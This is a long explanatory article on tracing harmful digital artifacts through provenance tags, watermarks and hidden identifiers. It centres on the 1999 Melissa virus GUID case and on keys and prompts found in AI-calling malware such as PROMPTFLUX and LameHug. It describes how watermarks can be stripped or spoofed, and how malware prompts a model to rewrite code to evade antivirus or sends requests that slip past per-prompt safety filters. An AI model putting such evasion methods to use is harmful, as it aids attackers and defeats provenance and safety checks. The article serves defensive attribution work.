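# Tracing harmful AI outputs by embedded identifiers: the Melissa virus case and what watermarks and provenance metadata can show

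## What it takes to trace an artifact to its source

Tracing a digital file means working back to whatever produced it, and often from there to the people behind it. Investigators have long done this with documents, photographs and malicious programs, partly by looking for identifying marks that software leaves in the files it saves. In a well-known case from 1999, investigators tracing the Melissa virus found an identifier hidden in a Word document. A fake photograph or phishing email may now come from a generative AI model that one company runs for a very large number of customers. Somebody who wants to stop the harm has to work out whether it came from one of those customers and, if so, which one.

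An *artifact* is the file or piece of content under investigation, such as a document, image, recording, text or program. A *provenance tag* is any identifier in or on an artifact that carries information about where the artifact came from. Engineers add some tags on purpose, and programs create others as a by-product of saving files. A *deployment* is one running use of an AI model, such as a company's own chatbot, an application that a customer builds on the company's programming interface, or a copy that someone runs on a private machine. The *provider* is the organisation that runs a model and offers it to others.

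### Metadata, hashes, signatures and watermarks

Metadata is information that describes a file and usually travels with it. A photograph has fields for the time and the camera, and an office document has fields for its author and its last edit. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that such fields are weak evidence because anyone who copies the file can rewrite them, and they often disappear when people share files on social media. Raw text has nowhere to store metadata, so a paragraph copied from a document into an email leaves the document's metadata behind. An organisation can keep the metadata in a separate repository, but an investigator who holds only the artifact needs some way to find the right entry.

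A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from an artifact's content, and the same content always gives the same hash. An investigator can compute the artifact's hash and look it up, which works if somebody stored an entry under that hash earlier. With a cryptographic hash, even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, so the lookup fails. A perceptual hash stays the same, or nearly the same, when an image is a little smaller or more compressed than the original, but two different images that look alike may also have similar hashes.

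A hash stored inside a file offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who alters the file can replace the hash with a new one. A digital signature is harder to forge because the signer computes it from the content and its metadata using a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but someone who changes the file cannot produce a new valid one without the private key. Metadata protected this way is called *signed metadata*. A valid signature shows that the key holder vouched for the metadata and that nothing has changed since, but not that the metadata is true. NIST compares the signature to a notary's stamp and gives the example of a camera that signs a photograph its own AI has already modified.

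A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image or the word choices of a text, that a detector with the right key can find. Because it is part of the content, it remains when someone copies and pastes. The simplest watermarks can only be detected as present or absent. Others hold a *payload*, a string of bits such as an account number, which can serve as a lookup key much as a hash can. Watermarks can also be combined with metadata. If a file loses its metadata as it moves across several platforms, the watermark can survive and link the file to a repository that holds the fuller record.

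### The levels at which a source can be named

In an invented case, a fundraising page shows a photograph of a burnt-out bakery with an appeal for money to rebuild it. No bakery burned down at that address. A donor complains, and an investigator downloads the image and asks who made it. That question has at least six answers, some much more useful than others.

The image has signed metadata from a company that offers an image model, so the investigator can name the provider. The metadata may also give the model version, which helps date the image. But the provider sells access to many other firms, and the deployment that produced this image was a greeting-card app that one of them built. The next level is the account. The app's developer has an account with the provider, while the app's users have accounts with the developer, so the provider's records may well identify only the developer.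 The level after that is the session, one continuous stretch of use, in which somebody asked for a bakery and then for more smoke damage. The final level is the person who typed those requests.

Getting from one level to the next takes further information because the levels do not correspond one to one. One model version runs in many deployments, and a deployment can switch from one version to another. A person can hold five accounts, and a family can share one. Even a tag that identifies the provider beyond doubt may contain nothing about the account.

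Detecting the text watermark of the AI company Anthropic gives an investigator a good lead on the provider, but not on the deployment or the user. According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a detector with Anthropic's key can estimate how likely it is that the company's model Claude was involved in writing a text, but nobody can recover the user, organisation or conversation from the mark. The watermark doesn't identify the deployment because Anthropic applies it at the model level. Supported models add it in the chatbot, in the coding tool, through the programming interface and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

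Microsoft uses a much more specific identifier. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, reverse-engineered Paint and found that it sends the user's prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, receives a GUID, and writes it into the pixels of the finished image. A GUID (globally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number generated so that no two objects share one. The Photos app does the same. This happens even when the model runs on the user's computer, and if the program fails to write the watermark, it returns an error instead of the image.

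So the tag belongs to a single output, which is narrower than a session. It is a number that only someone with access to Microsoft's records could translate into anything else. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026), a trade site's account of Li's findings, warns that such an image can in principle be matched to the user's account, since the image generator in Paint requires a Microsoft account and the program links consecutive prompts. This is a sensible inference, but taking apart the software on a PC cannot confirm it, because that doesn't show what the company's servers keep or for how long.

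Existing identifiers perhaps work worst at the level of deployments. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) uses "instance" for something close to a deployment and argues that current mechanisms are too coarse to pick one out. Technical documentation describes a system without identifying individual instances, and user accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. The paper compares instance IDs to serial numbers on consumer products, which make it possible to recall a faulty item or decide who is liable for it. Similarly, if a client complains about an AI instance or a third party hijacks one, it matters which instance it was.

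*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that investigators stop at the narrowest level the evidence justifies and state what access made the conclusion possible. For the bakery picture, someone who has only the file can name the provider, while someone with the app's logs may be able to name an account.

### From a tag to a person

Tracing an artifact to a person takes four steps: reading the tag, matching it to a record, using the record to find an account, and using other evidence to tie a person to that account. Much of the difficulty arises because different organisations usually control different steps.

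*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as sending messages or browsing websites. In the paper's setting, the provider logs every call to the model, including the input, output, time, session and account, but does not see what the agent does with the output. The victim sees the harm but not the log. The paper's main example is the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations, but the attack traffic contained nothing standard that would have pointed Hugging Face to OpenAI. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

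A tag on the artifact is one way to link it to an account. Chocron and colleagues propose marking the agent's input instead. An authorised party plants a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent is about to read, and the provider then finds the account by searching its logs for that string within a narrow time window.

The matching step also gives a standard for judging tags. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical ledger of every prompt and response, and counts a text as the provider's only if the ledger shows that the model generated it. In the strictest version, the text must match a recorded response word for word. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic in practice. The idea is still useful because it shows that a tag substitutes for a record. A watermark detector can be wrong, by chance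 or because of forgery, in cases that a complete ledger would have settled.

The tracing of computer intrusions offers a good precedent for the last two steps. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* works through a fictional attack on a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. Technical traces give the internet address of the machine that made the connection, and public registries give the internet provider responsible for that address. A subpoena to the provider may then yield the subscriber's name, unless the provider has already discarded its logs or shares one address among many customers. If it does, the subscriber turns out to be Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas who did not carry out the attack. Her computer was taken over from Greece by George, an intruder who belongs to a Russian crime group.

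Lin therefore distinguishes between the machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. An account with an AI provider is roughly comparable to Karen's computer. Jia and colleagues note that people share accounts and lose control of them, and that the person who publishes an image may not be the person who generated it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists access tokens and API keys as possible aids to attribution, but warns that identifiers can be stolen and that an IP address may not reliably identify a particular agent.

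In the bakery case, the account could belong to a student whose password leaked, or to someone who made the picture to illustrate a short story and posted it in a public gallery, where the fraudster found it. In the second scenario, every tag is genuine and every record is correct, but the account holder has defrauded no one. Identifying the fraudster would require other evidence, such as the bank account that received the donations.

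### Stripping, spoofing and inherited tags

*Stripping* is the loss of a tag, and it can happen without an adversary. A screenshot of an image does not keep its metadata, and saving the image in another format can also remove it. Some platforms and users remove metadata to protect privacy. Completely rewriting a text removes its watermark. The absence of a tag is therefore poor evidence that a person made the artifact. Anthropic lists many reasons why text from Claude may have no detectable mark, including that the passage is too short or came from a model that did not yet have watermarking.

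*Spoofing* means making an artifact carry a tag that names a source which did not produce it. With unsigned metadata, this only requires typing a different name into a field. Forging a signature or a watermark is harder. Stripping a tag leaves an investigator without an answer, but spoofing can lead to a *false attribution*, and the wrongly named party may then be held responsible. NIST mentions that abusive images from elsewhere could end up carrying the mark of a particular model, with legal consequences for the company that made the model.

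An identifier can also mislead when nobody has forged or removed anything, because copying a file copies its tags. An identifier written when a program creates an artifact shows that artifact's origin. If someone then edits the artifact and saves it under another name, the new file may keep the old identifier, which now shows only where an earlier version came from. If the fraudster paints a different name over the bakery's door, a watermark in the rest of the picture still leads to the short story's author. NIST describes the textual equivalent as "piggyback" spoofing, in which an attacker makes a small but damaging edit to a watermarked text, such as inserting toxic language, and the text still registers as the model's output.

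Anthropic warns that when people use Claude to proofread, translate or convert their own work, the result can carry Claude's mark even though the ideas and data came from elsewhere.

Two artifacts that share an identifier may have a common origin, or one may have started as a copy of the other. To tell which, an investigator has to know whether the software writes the identifier only once, when a user creates the file, or again at every save. The identifier that the Melissa virus shared with an older virus file raised this difficulty.

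## The Word identifier in the Melissa case

Word 97 wrote its identifier only once. Microsoft's *OFF98*, a support article for the Macintosh edition of Office, explains that the program generated the number when a user created a document and stored it in the file on saving. During the hunt for the virus's author, Louderback (1999) pointed out in *Is 'VicodinES' the Author of Melissa?* that the number stayed the same if somebody renamed the file or moved it to another computer. Melissa's number was left over from an older document that somebody had edited, but the people who first compared the numbers concluded otherwise.

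### How Word 97 built the number

People usually write the 16 bytes of a GUID as 32 hexadecimal digits. Windows programs obtained a GUID by calling a function named UuidCreate, according to Microsoft Systems Journal's *Editor's Note* (1999). The function combined several time values with the MAC address of the computer's network card. Every Ethernet card has a MAC address, a six-byte hardware address that lets a local network deliver data to the right machine. Those six bytes became the last six of the GUID.

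Simon (1999), in *Microsoft's Heavy Hand in the Cookie Jar*, told readers how to find the number in their own files by opening a Word 97 document as plain text and searching for "PID", which led to a label and a long number in braces. Simon's example was F96EB3B9-C9F1-11D2-95EB-0060089BB2DA. It breaks down as follows under the standard layout for time-based identifiers, which the current internet standard, IETF's *RFC 9562* (2024), still includes.

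| Digits | What they hold |
|---|---|
| F96EB3B9-C9F1-11D2 | The time, with the least significant group first, and a "1" that marks the identifier as time-based |
| 95EB | Mainly a counter that guards against duplicates if the computer's clock goes backwards |
| 0060089BB2DA | The network card's hardware address |

The time is a count of 100-nanosecond intervals since 15 October 1582, the first day of the Gregorian calendar. When the three groups are put in the right order and the marker is left out, the count corresponds to about 1 a.m. Universal Time on 22 February 1999. Anyone with the document could therefore work out when Word had generated the number and which network card was in the computer.

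Two documents created separately on one computer share the last twelve digits but differ in the digits that record the time. If all 32 digits agree, one file is almost certainly a copy of the other, or both are copies of a third. In March 1999 many people described the GUID as a serial number for a computer, which describes only its last twelve digits. Louderback described it that way too, but recognised that a match could also mean two files came from the same original document.

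Even the card address was a weak identifier. A computer without a network card had no such address, and Simon notes that many home computers didn't have a card yet. The address doesn't give the owner's name, though according to the IETF standard it reveals at least the card's manufacturer and possibly more. Nothing in a file proves that UuidCreate produced the number, either. For example, the editor of Microsoft Systems Journal signed the note with an invented GUID, 4A6F7365-7068-522E-466C-616E6967656E, whose bytes spell "JosephR.Flanigen" in ASCII.

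### From the newsgroup to the arrest

On Friday 26 March 1999, somebody posted a file called LIST.ZIP to alt.sex, a public Usenet discussion group. It contained a Word document, LIST.DOC, that supposedly listed passwords for pornographic websites (Whalley, *Melissa*, 1999). The document also contained a macro, a small program that Word can run when a user opens the file. If the user allowed macros and had Microsoft's email program Outlook, the macro sent the document to the first 50 entries in each address book it could read.

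The CERT Coordination Center, a computer security team at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports at about two that afternoon, US Eastern time. *Melissa Macro Virus* (Vatis, 1999), the FBI's testimony to a House subcommittee, mentions a company with 500 employees that received 32,000 messages in 45 minutes. By 12 April, 233 organisations had reported 81,285 affected machines.

Fredrik Björck, a Swedish virus tracker, noticed that Melissa resembled macro viruses by a writer who used the name VicodinES. Richard M. Smith, the president of a small Massachusetts software company, then downloaded files from VicodinES's website and compared their GUIDs with Melissa's. Weeks earlier, he had helped bring the GUIDs in Office documents to public attention. On Monday 29 March he emailed Wired to report a match. An anonymous post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Melissa and Microsoft GUID*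 (1999), quotes the email. By Tuesday he had told the Associated Press that he thought VicodinES was responsible, and had given his findings to the FBI, according to InternetNews' *Experts Continue To Search for Melissa's Author*.

This trail led to Florida. The Independent reported that the searchers had narrowed the hunt to Access Orlando, an internet provider whose customers included virus writers and collectors. Its projects manager said he understood that Melissa had come from a client, who was taking down the web page. Another trail led to Tennessee, where a small company hosted the site of Codebreakers, a group thanked in a short message in the virus code. The Los Angeles Times' *Alleged Spreader of Melissa Virus Arrested in N.J* calls the search for VicodinES a dead end. It reports that VicodinES had written some of the code used in Melissa, which was not in itself a crime, but had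 not released the virus.

Other people looked for the first posting. Researchers at the antivirus company Network Associates used software that scanned newsgroups to trace the virus to alt.sex and to an America Online (AOL) user called "Sky Roket", according to *Suspected Creator Of Melissa Virus Arrested* (Casatelli, 1999). That user was a civil engineer in Washington state who had nothing to do with the virus. *Melissa Tracked To User Name 'Sky Roket'* (Satran, 1999) reports that somebody had stolen the account and that Network Associates had linked the same name to other viruses going back more than a year.

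AOL then contacted the New Jersey authorities, on Monday 29 March according to the Los Angeles Times. In InternetNews' *Suspected Melissa Virus Creator Caught*, published after the arrest, a spokeswoman for the state's attorney general said an AOL lawyer had called "two days ago", which would put the call in the middle of the week. There may have been more than one call. With AOL's help, investigators traced the posting to Monmouth Internet, a New Jersey provider. Monmouth handed over its records of internet use for 26 March, according to Tech Monitor.

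The records led to David L. Smith, a 30-year-old network programmer, who is a different person from Richard Smith. On Thursday 1 April police and FBI agents searched his apartment in Aberdeen Township and took his computer. They used what they found to obtain an arrest warrant and arrested him that evening at his brother's house. (The FBI's testimony gives the date as 2 April.) He pleaded guilty in December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002), he admitted creating the virus and releasing it from his home computer.

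### A copy of the Shiver document

Richard Smith described the GUID comparison in a letter to RISKS Digest (1999), a moderated forum on the dangers of computer systems, three weeks after the arrest. He and Rishi Khan had found that Melissa's GUID matched that of a Word document carrying an older macro virus, Shiver, which somebody using the alias ALT-F11 had created in August 1998. Smith and Khan concluded that whoever made the Melissa file had copied the Shiver document and replaced the Shiver code with Melissa's.

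They had good reasons to think so. Both documents contained the same list of websites, and their revision logs matched except for one additional entry in Melissa's. A revision log is a hidden list in an old Word file of the names and file paths under which people had previously saved it. Saving an existing document once more should produce exactly this difference. Two documents merely created on the same computer would share a card address, but there is no reason for them to share a history of saves.

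The last edit took place 30 minutes before the posting. Richard Smith inferred that the virus's author had developed the macro in a separate document and combined it with the Shiver list at the last minute. If so, that separate document probably had its own GUID, which the public never saw. The GUID that circulated most likely contained the card address of ALT-F11's computer, or of another machine that ALT-F11 could use in August 1998.

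Anyone who assumed the number identified Melissa's author would therefore have looked for the wrong computer, unless ALT-F11 and David Smith were the same person or shared a computer. Comparing the number with the network card in Smith's computer might even have seemed to clear him.

In the same issue of RISKS Digest, Jiri Baum asked what use a globally unique identifier was if it wasn't unique. Baum argued that people so often make a new document by modifying an old one that duplicates turn up exactly where they are most likely to matter. Baum thought a purely random number would probably be better. A random number would have kept the card address out of the file but would not have prevented duplicates, innocent or deliberate.

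The accounts differ on which files matched. In his March email to Wired, Richard Smith said that Melissa's GUID also appeared in "many" of the Word files in VicodinES's toolkits. Louderback found that GUID in only one file on the website, PSD2000.doc, and reported that the others had different GUIDs. The April letter names the Shiver document and does not repeat the claim about the toolkits.

All three files would have the same number if PSD2000.doc also began as a copy of the Shiver document or of its source. That would explain some of the evidence, but "many" and "one" can't both be right about the same set of files. Perhaps one comparison used the whole number and the other used only the card address, which would match more often, but this is a guess. The April letter deserves the most weight because its conclusion is based on the website lists and the revision logs as well as the GUID.

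The Los Angeles Times credits a Swedish programmer with using the number to identify VicodinES. But in Richard Smith's own accounts, Björck noticed the similar style first and the GUIDs came afterwards. So the lead to VicodinES came from the style, and the number seemed to confirm an existing suspicion, which may be why so many people found it convincing.

### David Smith's name in the revision logs

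Richard Smith had downloaded about ten of VicodinES's Word documents from the website. In the hidden data of two or three, he found the name David L. Smith or the initials DLS, which were more specific than a network card address. One of these documents was a virus-writing toolkit from July 1998, whose revision log contained the name several times and no other names.

The letter to RISKS Digest includes part of that file as a hex dump, a printout of its raw bytes. One entry in the log contains the name "David L Smith" and the location of a document called "Convert Beta" on the desktop of a Windows computer. The next entries list the same name with automatic recovery copies of that document, which Word makes while somebody is working. The title "VicodinES VBA String Converter" appears further on, followed by the name again. (VBA is the programming language of Office macros.) A person whose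 copy of Word was set up in the name of David L Smith appears to have spent some time editing the toolkit.

Word could not display the log, and Richard Smith found it only with a hex dump program. He added that he had seen many people's names in other virus construction kits.

On its own, the name would have given police a poor starting point. Word took it from the program's settings, where users could type anything, and many people in the United States must have been named David L. Smith. The name became much stronger evidence once police had a suspect of that name whom they had identified in another way, because the two lines of evidence were independent.

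The name in the toolkit also bears on whether David Smith was VicodinES. New Jersey officials said he was not, and Tech Monitor reports that the authorities thought he had downloaded viruses by VicodinES and modified them. But a downloader's name would normally end up in his own copy, whereas Richard Smith found David Smith's name in the copy on VicodinES's website. So either David Smith worked on the toolkit before it was posted there, or someone else had set up Word in his name, or he was VicodinES.

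After the arrest, Louderback collected further evidence in *Is David Smith VicodinES?*. The email that cancelled VicodinES's website had come from an address belonging to Monmouth Internet, David Smith's internet provider. In a 1997 interview, VicodinES mentioned a first computer in around 1982, which suggested an age of about 30, and ice cream from Shop Rite, a supermarket chain with most of its stores in New Jersey. Smith and VicodinES both worked with computers and had used online names that referred to pills.

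Most of these similarities would fit many programmers in the region. The shared provider is better evidence, although Monmouth had other customers. Louderback concedes that Melissa and VicodinES's viruses differed in programming style, and concludes that David Smith and VicodinES at least knew each other. The guilty plea didn't settle whether Smith was VicodinES, since he could admit to creating Melissa without admitting to anything VicodinES had written. The Monmouth address and the revision log together make a close connection likely, but they don't prove that the two were one person.

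### How the connection records located him

Many people remember the case as one in which a number hidden in a Word file identified the virus's author. That account began the day after the arrest. The Register's *Alleged Melissa maker nicked* (1999) credited both AOL and Microsoft's document numbers in its subheading, but the article added that the authorities had not confirmed the numbers' role. The New York Times' *When Privacy Is More Perilous Than the Lack of It* was less careful, stating that the serial number had "helped Federal agents identify the computer responsible". The US Attorney's remark at the sentencing that virus writers "invariably" leave "electronic fingerprints" could easily be taken as a reference to the number too.

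This story overstates the GUID's role in the arrest. The official accounts attribute the arrest to AOL's tip and the investigation that followed, and neither the U.S. Department of Justice release nor Vatis's testimony mentions a document identifier. The Register's *Justice mysteriously delayed for 'Melissa' author* (2001) likewise reports that police traced the hijacked AOL account to David Smith.

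The connection records worked differently from the number in the file. David Smith told the court that he had posted the document using a stolen AOL account and his own account with a local provider. Presumably he connected to the internet through Monmouth and signed on to AOL from there. AOL's record of the session would then have contained the name of the stolen account's owner and an internet address belonging to Monmouth. Monmouth's records could show which customer was using that address at the time. According to Louderback's second article, investigators tracked the address directly to Smith's account on the day of the posting.

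Levine (1999), who writes about the internet and was replying to a mailing-list message about the case, gives a slightly different version. As he understood it, investigators searched a newsgroup archive for the earliest copy, asked AOL for the session data, including the caller's telephone number, and looked up the number. The Los Angeles Times also reports that officials used information from AOL to track down a telephone number, but it isn't clear which company's records supplied it. In either version, the stolen password hid the caller's name, but police could trace the connection because companies still had the relevant records several days later.

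The police could have followed the same route from the newsgroup to AOL, to Monmouth and to the apartment even if the author had removed the GUID before posting the document.

Levine calls the identifier a "red herring" because it led back to another person, who had written the Word file into which the culprit put the virus. This is fair as a judgment of its use in locating David Smith. The Los Angeles Times, however, calls it a piece of the puzzle. The identifier correctly showed that the Melissa file descended from the Shiver document, and checking it was part of what led Richard Smith to go through the files in which he found David Smith's name. But Björck's comparison of styles had already pointed to the same website, and the official accounts don't credit the name with any part in the arrest.

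### Normal.dot and the earliest copy

Copies of LIST.DOC all had the GUID of the Shiver document, but Melissa also spread to other documents. By default, Word based new documents on a template file called Normal.dot. The CERT advisory, reprinted in Computer underground Digest's *Volume 11 : Issue 20* (1999), explains that the macro copied itself into this template when a user opened an infected document. Documents the user later created from the template would then contain the macro too. Whalley's analysis adds that the code could copy itself from a document into the template and from the template into other documents.

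Suppose that an accountant opened LIST.DOC on the Monday. The virus mailed LIST.DOC to the accountant's contacts and infected Normal.dot. That afternoon the accountant wrote a budget in Word and sent it to a colleague, who opened it. The virus now ran on the colleague's computer and mailed the budget to up to 50 entries in each of the colleague's address books. The budget carried the same virus as LIST.DOC, but its GUID contained the time at which the accountant had created it and the address of the accountant's network card. (If the accountant's computer had no network card, the last part would have been of no use to anyone.)

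Somebody who received the budget and read its GUID would have traced it to a victim. Victims' documents went out widely enough for Whalley to report that the virus was sending people's confidential files. This also undermines a suggestion, reported by InternetNews during the hunt, that investigators might identify the virus's author by examining documents with Melissa attached. In most of those documents, the macro came from David Smith but the GUID came from whoever had created the document.

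The earliest copy was therefore much more valuable than the thousands that came later, which is why Network Associates' search of the newsgroups was useful. According to Casatelli, the file's origin time was close to the time of the posting, which suggested that the virus had started there. Finding the first copy ruled out the victims' GUIDs but not ALT-F11's, which had been in the document before Melissa was added.

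The first copy was also easier to trace for a reason unrelated to the Word file: it was attached to a newsgroup message with an account name and a time, which AOL could look up. A copy that arrived by email on the Monday came from another victim's account.

### The dispute over privacy

Microsoft was already withdrawing the identifier when Melissa appeared. On 19 March, a week before the outbreak, the company sent customers a newsletter, *New Patches Address Privacy Concerns* (1999), announcing two free downloads for the following week. One would stop Office 97 from putting the identifier into new documents, and the other would remove it from existing ones. Microsoft had also decided that the forthcoming Office 2000 would not insert the identifier.

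According to the newsletter, independent developers could use the number to build tools that tracked documents, for example to repair links between them, but few had done so. Microsoft argued that it was "not possible to reliably determine the author of a document" because part of the number came from a network card and not from the user's identity. The support article for the Macintosh makes a narrower claim, that nobody could identify the author without intimate knowledge of the computer used to create the document.

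This was true of a document considered alone. Simon objected that an investigator may well have a second document. In his example, an employee writes an ordinary memo to the boss and also sends an anonymous complaint to the government. If the boss gets both files, the last twelve digits of their GUIDs show that they came from the same machine. The boss doesn't need a register of network cards, because the memo already has a name on it. Simon agreed with Microsoft that the address identified a machine and not a person, but thought this was little comfort in many cases.

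When customers registered Windows 98, their computers sent Microsoft a hardware number that ended in the same card address, and according to Simon this happened even if they had chosen not to send hardware information. If Microsoft kept these numbers in a database, it might have been able to match the address in a document to a customer's name. The newsletter replied that the two numbering systems were unrelated and "never converge". They may have had unrelated purposes, but if both contained the card address, anyone with access to both could have compared them.

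Microsoft promised to delete the hardware numbers of customers who had not agreed to send them, and Microsoft Systems Journal announced that the next release of Windows 98 would no longer generate the number. Simon doubted that outsiders could ever check the deletion, but he thought it unlikely that the company had put numbers in Office documents to track people. A contributor to the Interesting People mailing list similarly defended the engineers, arguing that GUIDs existed so that computers could agree on the names of objects such as files and program components, and that the designers had probably never expected anyone to use them to identify people.

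Melissa changed the argument about the GUID, because the number now seemed to have helped catch a criminal. The anonymous contributor who quoted Wired on the Cypherpunks list suspected that Microsoft had added it for the police, but offered no evidence. The contributor also predicted that if the GUID led to the virus's author, there would be pressure to put similar tags into other kinds of software, and to keep them secret so that they would work.

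That pressure would have rested largely on a misunderstanding of the case. Levine was responding to a report that a critic was troubled by the use of both AOL's help and the Microsoft number. He thought the investigation had gone as it should. By his account, the police had obtained the subpoenas they needed and asked for the minimum information about one session, not records of everyone who used AOL that week. On this view, the case supports targeted access to connection records but gives little support for putting hidden numbers in everybody's documents.

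Soon after Microsoft withdrew the GUID, its programs were marking documents again. Leonhard (2002), in *Office XP document numbers can be linked to individual machines*, found that Outlook 2002 added a ten-digit number to any Office document that a user attached to an email, along with the sender's email address, display name and subject line. The number remained even if the recipient edited the document, renamed it and sent it back. The sender's computer kept a list of these numbers, with the name and location of each document, apparently for the last 99 attachments. The number contained no hardware address, but someone who could examine a suspect's computer could look for it in that list.

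## Identifiers that AI tools leave by accident

Microsoft did not intend the Word GUID to serve as evidence, and AI tools now leave similar accidental traces. Malware that calls a language model usually contains a password for it. People who copy a chatbot's answer sometimes also copy fragments of its internal formatting, and some coding assistants save a developer's instructions in files beside the code. Investigators found all three kinds of trace in 2025 and early 2026. The passwords can help investigators most, because each one belongs to a particular account.

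### Access keys in malware

Some recent malware sends prompts to a language model while running on the victim's computer, then executes the code or commands it receives. Companies that sell access to models respond only to requests that include an API key, a secret string issued to each customer to identify their programs and bill the right account. A malware author who uses such a service needs a key, and the easiest place to put it is inside the program. Anyone who obtains the program can then extract both the key and the prompts.

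Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, used this weakness to search for such malware. *LABScon25 Replay* describes their year-long search of VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files for scanning. They looked for strings in the format of a provider's keys. OpenAI's keys, for example, contain the characters T3BlbkFJ, which are "OpenAI" in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. That part is the same for every customer, so it identifies only the provider. The rest of the key is unique and can be traced to an account, but only by OpenAI.

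The search produced more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, reports that most of the files were harmless leaks rather than malware, presumably from developers who had forgotten to remove their own keys. The researchers therefore also searched for prompts and had a language model judge whether each one looked malicious. This is how they found MalTerminal, a program that asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

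MalTerminal sends its requests to an OpenAI web address that stopped working in late 2023, according to Dataconomy (2025), so its author presumably wrote it before then. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack and thought it could be a security tester's experiment, but the prompts and the date don't show whether its author was a tester or a criminal.

Google could see more of another case because it was both the investigator and the provider. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that contains a key for Google's Gemini models. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour so that antivirus software will not recognise it. The prompt requires each rewrite to include the same key, because the next rewrite would fail without it. Two copies could therefore share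 very little code but still contain the same key, which would link them much as a GUID links two edited copies of a Word document.

Google disabled the accounts and other "assets" associated with PROMPTFLUX, and presumably the key helped it find them. It still could not connect the malware to any known group. The file names suggested a financial motive, which is too common to identify anyone. The key did not identify the model version either, because the program requested the "latest" release of one Gemini model, which could change from month to month.

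### When the key belongs to someone else

The LameHug malware shows how a key can lead to the wrong person. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, discovered it on 10 July 2025 in emails that impersonated ministry officials. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers. Cato Networks extracted the prompts, which asked for commands to collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. Its *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025) reports that the attackers used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, which serve the same purpose as API keys.

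Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the attackers had probably stolen the 270 tokens. If so, each token would lead an investigator to another victim, like the AOL customer whose account David Smith used to post Melissa. The attackers also sent LameHug from a compromised email account, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*.

CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, repeats the attribution without the qualification. Neither Cato Networks nor Google cites the tokens as evidence for the attribution.

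Connection records are less helpful here than they were in 1999. The malware runs on the victim's computer, so its requests to Hugging Face come from the victim's internet address. The attackers' address would appear in the logs only if they had used the same token, for example to test the program, without hiding their connection. Any early test requests may be the most useful entries, like the first copy of Melissa.

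Even a key that nobody has stolen may not identify one user. SentinelOne reports that companies often copy the same AI key into many internal applications. If one of those applications produces something harmful, the key identifies the company but perhaps not the application, let alone the employee.

Malware authors can also avoid leaving a useful key. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that starts with a built-in Gemini key but can receive a new one from its operators. An investigator who extracts the key from a captured copy may get one that the operators no longer use. PromptLock, a proof-of-concept ransomware program, needs no commercial provider. According to SonicWall, it uses OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b through an interface compatible with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Anyone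 can download that model, so investigators cannot trace its name to an account, and OpenAI has no record of what a private copy generates.

### Prompts as search strings

PromptLock still contains its prompts. Other customers could use the same prompt, but its exact wording can be distinctive enough for a provider to search for it in its logs, if the malware uses a provider and the logs still exist. The planted strings that Chocron and colleagues propose would work the same way, except that here the malware's author supplied the string.

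The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives example prompts from HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write its second stage. One prompt requests a short program that downloads a file and runs it. Google notes that such a request is unlikely to seem malicious out of context. A safety filter that checks each prompt separately may well let it through, but a search for the exact wording could still find every account that sent it. One of those accounts might belong to a researcher who had taken the malware apart and tried the prompt. Google has not connected HONESTCUE to any known group, but small changes across many samples and a single VirusTotal uploader suggest that one person or a small team is responsible.

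Attackers sometimes send identifying strings to the AI provider themselves, before anyone has to search for them. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained its control server's web domain and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used them to disrupt TEMP.Zagros's wider campaign. The mistake linked Gemini activity directly to attack infrastructure, without a stolen credential in between.

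### Citation markers in the MAHA report

In May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that some of the studies the report cited did not exist. A Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald, *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, then reported that some web addresses in the footnotes had the string "oaicite" attached.

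The string appears to be part of a placeholder that ChatGPT normally turns into a clickable citation. If the conversion fails, the placeholder stays in the answer, and anyone who copies the answer copies the placeholder too.

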